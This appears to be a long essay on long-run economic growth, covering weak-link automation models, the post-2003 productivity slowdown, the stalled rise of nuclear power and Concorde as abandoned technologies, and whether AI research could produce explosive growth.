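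Another line of research studies automation, the shift of tasks from workers to machines. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks, each done by either workers or machines. A weak link is an essential task that improves slowly and so holds back total output. For example, a restaurant with an infinitely fast dishwasher still has to wait for its cooks.

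How much a weak link matters depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if tasks can't replace each other at all, and which is below 1 when every task is essential. With two equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, output is:

Y = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

Here a and b are the amounts of each task. If both start at 1, output is 1. If a machine then does ten times as much of the first task, output rises to 1.8. If the machine becomes infinitely productive, output rises only to 2, because the second task has not improved. At an elasticity of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the limit is about 1.35.

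Spending on computers supports this view. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but computing became so cheap that the share of business income going to computers and related technology fell from about 4.3 percent to 3 percent, and the income went to whatever was still scarce. If tasks could easily replace each other, firms would have moved much more of their production to the tasks that computers do cheaply, and that share should have risen.

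### What would have happened without new automation

Jones and Tonetti use this model to estimate how much growth the United States would have lost if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. Machines could go on improving at the tasks they already did, but everything else would stay with people. The calculation works as follows:

1. Productivity data for private business from 1950 to 2023 show that total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year.
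2. The AI system ChatGPT listed the tasks in each sector and judged which ones machines did in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and took over roughly 1.7 percent of the remaining ones each year.
3. Combining these figures gives the speed at which machines and people improved. Machines got better at their tasks by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did, while people and all other sources together contributed about −0.1 points.
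4. Productivity growth is that small contribution plus the machines' advantage, weighted by the share of income that goes to capital. With an average share of 35 percent, this gives −0.1 + (0.35 × 3.6), or about 1.2 percent.
5. Without new automation, the machines' tasks become so cheap that their share of income shrinks. In the model it falls almost to zero by 2023, whereas the actual share was 42 percent. The machines' rapid improvement then adds hardly anything to growth.

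As a result, at least 87 percent of productivity growth disappears. Over 73 years, productivity would have risen by about 12 percent instead of 140 percent.

A firm switches a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch adds nothing to productivity at first. Productivity rises later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't.

The 87 percent figure is very uncertain. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss is 57 percent, and with 0.5 it is 134 percent, meaning productivity would have fallen. The estimates from ChatGPT matter even more. If tasks were automated only half as fast as those estimates imply, the minimum gap between machines and people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and most of the evidence for the result disappears.

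Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and warn that the numbers in their draft may change. A summary of a talk they gave a month earlier, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), put automation's share of past growth at around half.

The result also depends on the starting date. Stopping automation in 1987 instead removes about half of later productivity growth in retail and software, and 20 percent in computer manufacturing. The experiment assumes that machines and people would have improved at the same rates as they did with automation. But inventors who couldn't automate new tasks would probably have worked harder on better tools for the old ones, so the true loss may be smaller.

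### Dependence on automation and on one invention

Even if the 87 percent is accurate, it doesn't mean growth depended on any single invention. The experiment removes every new use of machines after 1950, including industrial robots, barcode scanners, spreadsheets and combine harvesters on farms that didn't yet have them. If only one of these had been missing, people or some other machine would have done its tasks. For example, offices automated some calculations with punched-card machines before they had computers.

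But weak links also make it harder to do without an invention that has no substitute. If only one technology can automate a large group of tasks and it fails, those tasks will improve only as fast as the people doing them, and better technology for other tasks can't make up for that.

This is probably a greater danger now than in 1950. Factories and offices then had many different repetitive jobs, which engineers could automate with many different machines. A larger share of the work that remains requires judgement, conversation or skilled movement in unfamiliar places. If AI is the only practical way to automate most of that work, relying on automation is nearly the same as relying on AI.

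Growth in recent decades therefore seems to have depended on new technologies continuing to arrive and automate more tasks, but not on which technology was leading. This partly supports both explanations of the steady 2 percent growth.

### The slowdown since the 1970s

Growth has varied around its long-run average. Output per hour in American business grew by nearly 3 percent a year from the late 1940s to 1973, then about half as fast for the next two decades. Growth sped up in the mid-1990s, as firms adopted computers and the internet, and slowed again about ten years later.

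Total factor productivity shows the second slowdown clearly:

| | 1990–2003 | From 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.1 percent a year | 0.6 percent a year (to 2022) |
| Manufacturing | 1.6 percent a year | 0.4 percent a year (to 2021) |

A slowdown like this is easy to miss in the long record. If output grows half a percentage point more slowly for 20 years, it ends up about 10 percent below its old path, which is barely visible on a graph where output rises almost twentyfold.

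In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argues that the century after 1870 was exceptional. Electric light, running water, cars, telephones and modern medicine changed almost every part of daily life, and many of these changes could happen only once. Since 1970, Gordon says, progress has been concentrated in entertainment, communication and information, which are a smaller part of what people need.

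Gordon also expected an ageing population, inequality, government debt and slower gains in education to hold back incomes, and forecast that output per person would grow by only 0.8 percent a year until 2040. It grew about twice as fast as that between 2015 and 2024. That is a short period, but the forecast looks too pessimistic so far.

The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar argument in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He says that Americans had picked the "low-hanging fruit" of free land, major inventions waiting for wider use, and bright children with little schooling. But he expected growth to recover eventually, once new technologies began to produce larger gains. Gordon's and Cowen's accounts both resemble the second explanation of the steady 2 percent, with the great inventions no longer arriving fast enough.

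Physical limits may explain part of the slowdown. A large electric motor already turns about 95 percent of its electricity into motion, so even a perfect one would do only about 5 percent more work with the same power. Airliners have flown at about the same speed since the 1960s because air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound. But these limits apply to particular methods, and people can often get what they want in another way, such as by replacing a flight with a video call. So physical limits are a good reason to expect individual technologies to level off, but weaker evidence that the whole economy will.

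The number of researchers has also grown more slowly. In the United States, its growth rate fell from 3.2 percent a year between 1981 and 2002 to 2.1 percent between 2002 and 2014, and in Japan it fell from 3.3 percent to 0.5 percent. With a β of 3, the American decline would eventually reduce productivity growth by almost 0.4 percentage points, close to the fall in private business. But the model adjusts slowly, so only about 0.1 points of this would appear in the first ten years. The decline may become an important drag on growth, but it can't explain why productivity growth slowed so quickly after 2003.

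### Mismeasurement and delay

Some economists think mismeasurement explains part of the slowdown, since GDP largely leaves out the value of free services such as search engines, maps and social networks. Jones replies that productivity slowed even more in manufacturing, the sector that statisticians measure best, than in the rest of the economy. GDP also missed much of the benefit of earlier inventions, such as electric light and antibiotics, so measurement errors can explain a slowdown only if they have grown.

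American statistics may miss more of the return on American research than they used to. Fort and colleagues note that many American firms now design products at home and make them abroad, and that some also record their profits in other countries. The gap probably makes the slowdown look somewhat worse than it is, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the slowdown.

A more hopeful explanation is that new technologies take time to raise growth. Jones points out that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and Crafts found an even longer delay for steam. Firms first have to redesign their buildings, retrain their workers and reorganise work, so they bear the costs of a new technology before they see most of the gains.

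A delay between adopting a technology and seeing faster growth is a poor explanation for the slowdown after 2003, because by then businesses had been using computers for about half a century and had just seen a decade of faster growth from them. Such a delay is more plausible for recent advances in AI. The private-business figures end in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, so they can't show whether AI will end the slowdown.

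## Nuclear power and technologies that societies give up

Societies sometimes give up a technology on purpose, whereas nobody chose the slowdown in American productivity. Nuclear power is the best modern test of how fully they can do so. It has supplied electricity for about seventy years, and for much of that time large movements have tried to end it.

### From rapid growth to a shrinking share

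A nuclear power station splits uranium atoms to boil water, and the steam drives a turbine. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* dates the first nuclear electricity to the mid-1950s and the industry's rapid growth to the 1970s and 1980s. Between 1975 and 1988 the world added 250 gigawatts of capacity, according to What is Nuclear's *Economics of nuclear power*, or roughly twenty large reactors a year.

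Nuclear power's share of world electricity peaked at 17.5 percent in 1996 and had fallen to 8.8 percent by 2025. *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026) summarises the annual survey that gives these figures. Green campaigns against nuclear power, but the industry's own association gives almost the same numbers. Nuclear output set a record in 2025, at about 2,700 terawatt-hours, but its share had halved because total electricity supply grew much faster.

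The record also depends on China. Outside China, nuclear output was 14 percent lower in 2025 than in 2006. LB.ua's *Атомного ренесансу не існує є лише Китай та росія* reports from the same survey that the world started up 104 reactors and closed 106 between 2006 and 2025. China started up 53 and closed none, so the rest of the world started up 51 and closed 106.

### Construction costs in three countries

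Construction accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). Researchers usually compare "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if builders finished the plant in one night.

The figures in the table come from *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke) and *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020). They are based on different exchange rates and different years' dollars, so only the large differences between them are meaningful.

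| Country | Overnight cost over time | Recent cost per kilowatt | Construction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Up about tenfold from the 1960s to the 2000s | $8,000–10,000 | 3–5 years in the 1960s, then 12–17 years |
| France | At least doubled over the same period | Over $10,000 | 5–8 years for the main early series |
| South Korea | Fell steadily | $2,000–4,000 | Below the world median since 1990 |

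France's newest reactor, Flamanville 3, was connected to the grid 18 years after construction began. Infodujour's *Nucléaire : la France rattrapée par le climat, l'Ukraine par la guerre* adds that the estimated cost of six more reactors has risen 41 percent since 2021, to 72.8 billion euros.

Wright's law predicts that costs fall as production grows, but Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the costs of American reactors rose by 115 percent with each doubling of capacity, so three doublings multiplied them by about ten. The pattern held even within standard designs, and in three of the four most common ones, the first plant was the cheapest.

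Lang (2016), in *Nuclear power learning rates*, finds that American nuclear costs fell by 23 percent per doubling until about 1970, and argues that this could happen again. At that rate, five doublings would cut costs by almost three quarters. But Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that the early plants were small demonstration reactors or were built under unusual fixed-price contracts. Their falling costs are therefore weak evidence about large modern reactors.

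### Why American costs rose

Equipment was a minor cause of the rise in reactor construction costs. Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the costs of a single reactor design between 1976 and 1987, and attributed 72 percent of the increase to indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings.

Regulation explains much of that. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Builders had to apply many of the new rules to half-finished plants, so they tore out completed work and waited for new drawings. In a 1980 study of workers on nuclear sites, nearly three quarters of working hours were lost or unproductive. Some of the new rules were necessary, since designers had not considered earthquakes until a company proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault in California.

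Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to measure regulation's share of the increase for the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor. Direct interference by safety staff accounts for about 30 percent of the rise in the building's cost between 1976 and 2017. Safety concerns also influenced the building's redesign and probably some of the lost productivity, so 30 percent is better read as a minimum.

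The decline had already begun when accidents made it worse. Koomey and colleagues note that 40 percent of American cancellations came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down. Productivity on nuclear building sites then dropped sharply in 1980.

They put more weight on slow growth in demand and on interest costs. A utility that expects demand to grow by 7 percent a year will plan to double its capacity in ten years. If demand grows by 2.5 percent instead, it needs only 28 percent more capacity and can cancel most of its projects. Delays also make each project more expensive. If a builder borrows at 7 percent and spends the same amount at the end of each year, interest adds 15 percent to the cost of a five-year project and 68 percent to a fifteen-year one.

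American companies lost their skill at building reactors after the cost increases of the 1970s, so the loss can't explain those increases, but it does make a long pause expensive to reverse. The companies began almost no reactors for three decades after 1979, then tried again at two sites. Workers there placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry estimates assume. The owners of one plant, in South Carolina, gave up in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

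Cheaper sources of electricity mainly hurt nuclear plants that were already running. Low gas prices and the falling costs of wind and solar power led several American owners to close reactors before their licences expired.

These causes reinforced one another, so it is hard to separate their effects. Changing rules probably raised costs the most at first. Weak demand then gave utilities little reason to pay those higher costs.

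### Why other countries did better

Conditions in the United States made it hard to learn from experience in building reactors. Greentech Media's *The problem with comparing learning rates across energy technologies* describes dozens of utilities hiring dozens of construction firms to build an ever-changing set of designs. In South Korea, one company designs, builds, owns and runs all the reactors, and the country started with large imported models that already worked.

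China has a similar record. Liu and colleagues find that its construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. Its firms learned to make parts that China had imported, some of them at half the price, while the state provided cheap loans, stable rules and a growing market. France was in between. It built its first large series quickly and consistently, but costs rose when it moved to bigger, more complex designs.

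In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus compared 349 reactors in seven countries and concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Koomey and colleagues replied that South Korea is the only one of the seven where costs fell in the modern era, and that its figures come from the utility and have not been independently audited.

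The objection is fair, and there are also few independent checks on Chinese costs. But construction times are much harder to misreport, and Chinese reactors typically take five or six years to build, about half as long as French or American ones. This suggests that costs don't have to rise, although they have in most countries.

### Germany's exit and the American restarts

Germany's reactors once supplied up to 30 percent of its electricity. DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026) traces the decision to close them. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 turned many Germans against nuclear power, and a government that included the Greens agreed on a gradual exit in 2000. A conservative government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but reversed that decision the next year, after a tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan.

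Germany closed eight reactors at once in 2011 and its last three in April 2023. Those three were then producing about 5 percent of the country's electricity (Zimová 2026, *German chancellor*). In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the exit a "major strategic mistake", but in March he said reversing it was impossible. His Social Democratic coalition partners oppose nuclear power, and to get a majority without them he would need votes from a far-right party that he refuses to work with.

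In June, a group of former plant managers told the German government that restarting reactors was technically feasible (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). A restart gets harder every year because the owners are dismantling all the plants.

In the United States, demand from data centres has improved the prospects of closed nuclear plants. The government is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart three of them, with a combined capacity of 2.25 gigawatts, according to Business Standard's *US to revive 3 shuttered nuclear plants to meet rising electricity demand*. Two have contracts with large technology companies. One of those two, in Iowa, was due to close in 2020 because replacing it with wind and other sources would save customers an estimated $300 million. No commercial reactor was previously known to have returned to service after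 its owner began to decommission it.

The American owners had closed these plants to save money, so higher prices were enough to change their minds. A German owner would also need a new law. But 2.25 gigawatts is less than 1 percent of the world's nuclear capacity, and nobody began building a large new American reactor in 2025.

### Concorde

Supersonic passenger flight ended without any government deciding to end it. Concorde, a British and French airliner, began carrying passengers in 1976. It flew at twice the speed of sound and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. It burned a lot of fuel for an aircraft with only about 100 seats, and its sonic boom kept it off most routes over land. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over its territory in 1973. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. A crash near Paris in 2000 killed 113 people, air travel slumped the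 following year, and British Airways and Air France retired the aircraft in 2003.

Engineers are now trying to revive supersonic passenger flight. The American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025, and NASA's X-59, which has a shape meant to soften the sonic boom, first flew that October. President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flights over land. Travellers have had no supersonic service for more than twenty years, but the underlying skills survived because air forces kept flying supersonic aircraft.

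### Bostrom's conditions for a chosen plateau

Humanity's choosing to stop was one of Bostrom's three possible explanations for a permanent plateau in technology. Bostrom thinks that such a choice would have to meet four conditions, and nuclear power can be tested against each:

1. Enough unwillingness must arise to overcome the pressure to innovate. Germany met this condition for one technology, and kept to its decision even when energy became scarce. In the United States, high costs did much of the work that public opposition did in Germany.
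2. The decision must hold everywhere, leaving no country or underground movement able to continue. Nuclear power clearly fails here. Reactors run in 31 countries, and China alone was building 37 in mid-2026.
3. It must last, even for tens of thousands of years. Germany abandoned its first exit after ten years. Taiwan completed its own in 2025 and has already begun a possible reversal, according to nuclear-news' *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026 is out* (2026).
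4. Enforcement must not itself transform the human condition. Germany passes easily, because a reactor is too large to hide and an ordinary law was enough. A worldwide ban on research that needs only a computer or a small laboratory might require constant surveillance of everyone, or drugs and devices that change what people want. Bostrom points out that such a world might no longer count as a plateau.

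The last condition conflicts with the two before it, because the surest ways to make a ban universal and permanent are also the most likely to transform human life.

These conditions are stricter than the pessimists need, since a century-long stall would require only the leading countries to stop for that long. Nuclear power does not meet even this weaker standard, because China expanded its use while others withdrew. The Ming court could end its ocean voyages with one decision, but no government today could end a technology worldwide. This is also an obstacle for proposals to ban or pause advanced AI.

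Bostrom allows that institutions could block progress without intending to, and the American experience with nuclear power makes this more believable than deliberate blocking. Thousands of separate rules, delays and cancelled orders ended reactor construction there, rather than a law. A general stall would require something similar in most industries and in every leading country at about the same time.

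### When substitutes make the loss small

People who gave up nuclear power kept using electricity from other sources. In 2025, solar panels generated more electricity worldwide than nuclear reactors for the first time, and solar and wind together generated more than twice as much as reactors, according to Hangül's *Elektrikte yenilenebilir üretim küreselde nükleeri geçti*.

The economic loss from abandoning a technology depends on how much people used it and how much more the replacement costs. Nuclear power supplies 9 percent of the world's electricity. If the world replaced all of it with something 50 percent more expensive, the average cost of electricity would rise by 4.5 percent. If electricity accounts for 3 percent of world output, the loss would be about 0.14 percent of output, or less than a month of growth at 2 percent a year.

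This sum leaves out the air pollution and global warming caused by coal and gas, which for decades were the usual replacement for nuclear power. It also leaves out how cheap nuclear power might have become. If Lang is right about the earlier trend, the world lost a source of very cheap energy, and no calculation based on today's prices would include that loss.

The loss can be much larger when a technology has no good substitute. No other airliner could match Concorde's speed, but few passengers were willing to pay for it. Giving up a technology that supports an essential task would be far worse, because that task would become a weak link.

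Stopping technology in general differs from giving up one technology, because every substitute is also a technology. When Germany closed its reactors, its engineers could work on wind turbines, batteries and power lines, and the closures gave them more reason to. A general halt would have to stop that work too, along with anything people invented to get around the ban.

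## AI in 2026 and the ways it could still disappoint

Germany had other sources of electricity when it gave up nuclear power, but AI may be the only way to automate most of the work that people still do.

AI could disappoint in three ways. It might be unable to do the work people expect. It might do the work and still leave economic growth almost unchanged. Or its development might stop, because governments ban it or because developers run short of chips, electricity or money. Evidence against one of these is rarely evidence against the others, since a model that proves famous theorems may add little to GDP, and governments may ban a model that is very useful.

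### What AI can do and where it is weak

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

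AI has also improved quickly at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for its newest model.

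METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

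AI can now do a wide range of work on a computer, but it is weaker at long tasks in messy real settings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They completed 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring the training of new models, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

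Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can grade, and that forecasts based on them increasingly diverge from what happens inside AI companies. This is a fair warning against assuming that an agent with a 27-hour time horizon can be left alone for 27 hours. But OpenAI's success rate on the shorter tasks also doubled in seven months, so its figures show AI lagging behind the benchmarks rather than reaching a limit.

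AI agents save little time when they succeed on only about half of tasks, so much of their benefit comes only once they are reliable. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes one. If the agent succeeds 46 percent of the time and the person does the whole task after each failure, the task takes an average of 1 + (0.54 × 3), or about 2.6 hours, which saves 13 percent. At a success rate of 90 percent, the average is 1.3 hours, which saves 57 percent.

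AI's prospects in physical work are harder to judge. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will go on rewiring renovated buildings, teaching kindergarten and looking after confused patients at night for at least several decades. The blog Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that growth requires, because robots now mainly need ordinary hardware engineering. If that forecast is badly wrong, AI could still be unable to do a large part of the world's work.

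### How AI could work and barely raise growth

Jones and Tonetti show how little even perfect automation might add if the remaining tasks are weak links, which hold back total output. They imagine that machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(e / (1 − e))

Here s is those tasks' share of GDP today, and e is the elasticity of substitution, which is low when tasks can't easily replace each other.

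| Tasks with infinite productivity | Share of GDP | Output if e = 0.3 | Output if e = 0.5 | Output if e = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2 percent | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work | 33 percent | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything | 95 percent | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

If e is 0.3, the value they prefer, unlimited thinking at no cost would make Americans 19 percent richer, about as much as nine years of growth at 2 percent. The result depends heavily on e, which nobody has measured for an economy in which machines do most of the thinking.

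Their full model adds a feedback loop in which automation leads to new ideas, and new ideas improve machines and so lead to more automation. They ran it with two different assumptions about how fast machines improve:

| | AI continues past automation | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement beyond people's | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
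| Growth in income per person | 2.5 percent by 2075 | Over 6 percent by 2030, nearly 10 percent by 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2 percent growth | 13 percent higher in 2060 | Infinite around 2060 |

In revised runs that Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 2.6 percent in the slow case and 13 percent by 2040 in the fast case.

Whether growth explodes in the model depends on the strength of the feedback, F. If F is above 1, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite. If F is below 1, growth approaches a steady rate of F × n / (1 − F), where n is population growth. F is 2.06 in the fast case and 0.95 in the slow case. With population growing by 1 percent a year, growth in the slow case would eventually reach 19 percent, but only after a very long time. If F were 0.90, the eventual rate would be 9 percent. This sensitivity is a good reason not to trust the model's predictions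 for the distant future, though its prediction of a slow start is more robust.

The fast explosion also requires machines to take over every essential task. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth in both cases eventually falls back towards the rate at which people improve, which the model sets at 0.5 percent a year.

Earlier forecasts were lower still. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. By the end of the decade, productivity would be less than 1 percent higher by Acemoglu's estimate and about 7 percent higher by Aghion and Bunel's. Such estimates depend on how many tasks AI can profitably do, and AI can do far more tasks now than when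 they were made.

### Why the gains can take decades to appear

A useful technology can lower measured productivity at first. Suppose a firm with 100 workers assigns four of them to reorganise its work around AI. It sells about 4 percent less for the same wages, and official statistics mostly don't count the reorganisation as investment. Two years later the new system raises output by 10 percent. If a fifth of all firms are reorganising and only a twentieth have finished, average productivity is 0.3 percent lower than before. When a fifth have finished and another fifth are still reorganising, it is 1.2 percent higher than before. Economists call this dip and recovery a J-curve.

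Automating part of a job may also change little until the rest is automated too. Jones points out that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them and they earn more. Radiologists do much besides reading scans. Self-driving cars completed a desert race in 2005 but have taken more than twenty years to spread.

Economists disagree about whether the American economy is past the productivity dip. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms entered a "harvest phase". But The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimates growth of about 1.9 percent that year, slightly below the long-run average. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost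 of Misreading the Data* starts from a higher figure, roughly 2.5 percent, but finds that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting either for hours or for how intensively firms used their workers and machines.

Building data centres can raise GDP even if nobody uses them well. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92 percent of its growth, as Fortune (2025) reported. He added that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced about half as much growth elsewhere.

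Furman's later estimate is much smaller. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) finds that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the money is spent on imports. A $100 million data centre with $70 million of imported equipment directly adds only $30 million to GDP. The accompanying stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6 percent. Furman describes the signs of productivity gains from using AI as "debatable and not large".

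That is the best summary of the evidence so far. The evidence doesn't show that AI will fail to raise growth, since an economy at the bottom of a J-curve would look much the same. But people can use the J-curve to excuse almost any disappointing figure, so those who believe in it should say how long they would wait for growth to rise.

### The case for explosive growth

AI could raise growth far more if it speeds up research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors linked by two feedback loops. In the technological loop, advances in one sector make research in others more productive. Better software, for instance, can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together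 are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

A simplified version with one sector shows why. As in Jones's growth model, suppose technology A grows at a rate of R / A^β, where R is research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research, better technology also increases R. Let the technological loop make R grow as A^t, and the economic loop as A^m. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to:

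A^(t + m − β)

Suppose β is 1 and t is 0.8. Without the economic loop, the exponent is −0.2, so each doubling of technology cuts its growth rate by 13 percent. With the economic loop, and m at 0.4, the exponent is +0.2, so each doubling raises the growth rate by 15 percent. The two loops together can therefore cause explosive growth even if each is too weak to cause it alone.

Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to recent trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5 percent of research tasks in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, with infinite output, within six years. Real output can't become infinite, but growth could become extremely fast before anything stopped it.

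Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, had criticised an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper for lacking this kind of detail. That version's model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI improving itself, and its researchers don't concentrate on bottlenecks, although firms would have good reason to. It also has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment while the human workforce grew slowly. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building them into a model. The separate sectors in Davidson and colleagues' model supply at least part of the missing detail.

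Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers three feedback loops: better AI software, better chip technology and greater chip production. It estimates that the chance of each loop sustaining accelerating progress on its own is about 50, 65 and 80 percent, respectively. If these chances were independent, there would be a 96.5 percent chance that at least one loop would work, but they aren't, because a war over Taiwan or an international ban could weaken all three.

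Some evidence now suggests that research is getting faster. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The factor was 1.9 on Anthropic's own index, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

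In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi thinks a simple extrapolation puts AI that fully improves itself less than a year away. The evidence is too weak to establish that timeline. Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most useful evidence from the public report, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. A doubling of speed could also be a single jump, whereas an explosion would require further increases.

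In informal votes, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, but weak links would produce a large gap between individual speed and the company's progress, because people who write code 12 times faster still have to wait for training runs and decide what to try next.

### Diminishing returns, parallel research and weak links

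The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that self-improving AI would soon exhaust the easy improvements, as human researchers do. People who expect an intelligence explosion accept that ideas get harder to find, but reply that AI can also supply more research effort. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than ideas get harder to find.

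Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to measure this for AI software, holding the number of chips and human researchers constant. Under that assumption, AI research needs progress in both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

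For each kind of progress, Tadepalli asks how many times it doubles when total research effort to date doubles. An explosion requires both answers to be above 1:

| | Best estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

An explosion occurred in 49 percent of simulations. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Even the best estimate, a return of 1.07, implies a seemingly gentle acceleration, since in the model's long run ten times as much total research raises the growth rate of technology by only about 17 percent. Tadepalli's model also leaves out possible shortages of computing power for experiments, so 49 percent may be too high.

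In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects that most such models let any number of researchers work usefully at the same time. Ten thousand engineers couldn't double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make changes, test them and learn from the results. If a project needs 12 experiments that each take a week and build on the last, it takes 12 weeks however many researchers join.

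Better tools can relax this limit. Accurate simulations let people test more designs at once, and better software for managing teams of agents reduces duplicated work. If these tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual prediction of an explosion still holds. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion comes later, and if much more slowly, growth may rise without accelerating indefinitely. Trammell still thinks an explosion is probable, partly because each AI researcher could also become more intelligent.

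A METR experiment gives a hint of how quickly returns can fall. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1 percent cost about $2,500 in human work. METR let six AI models each spend up to $10,000 per attempt. The best two achieved improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent, and beyond about $3,300 in spending, none was better value than people. The models were older than today's best and started from an already well-tuned program, so the result is better evidence of how returns diminish than of what current models can do.

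Weak links could hold back the wider economy even if AI research accelerates. Jones and Tonetti calculate that making software free would add only a percent or two to GDP, so the six-year result depends on AI transforming research and production outside software. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't change their result if tasks are automated fast enough. Bayesian Investor adds that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of general-purpose AI, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

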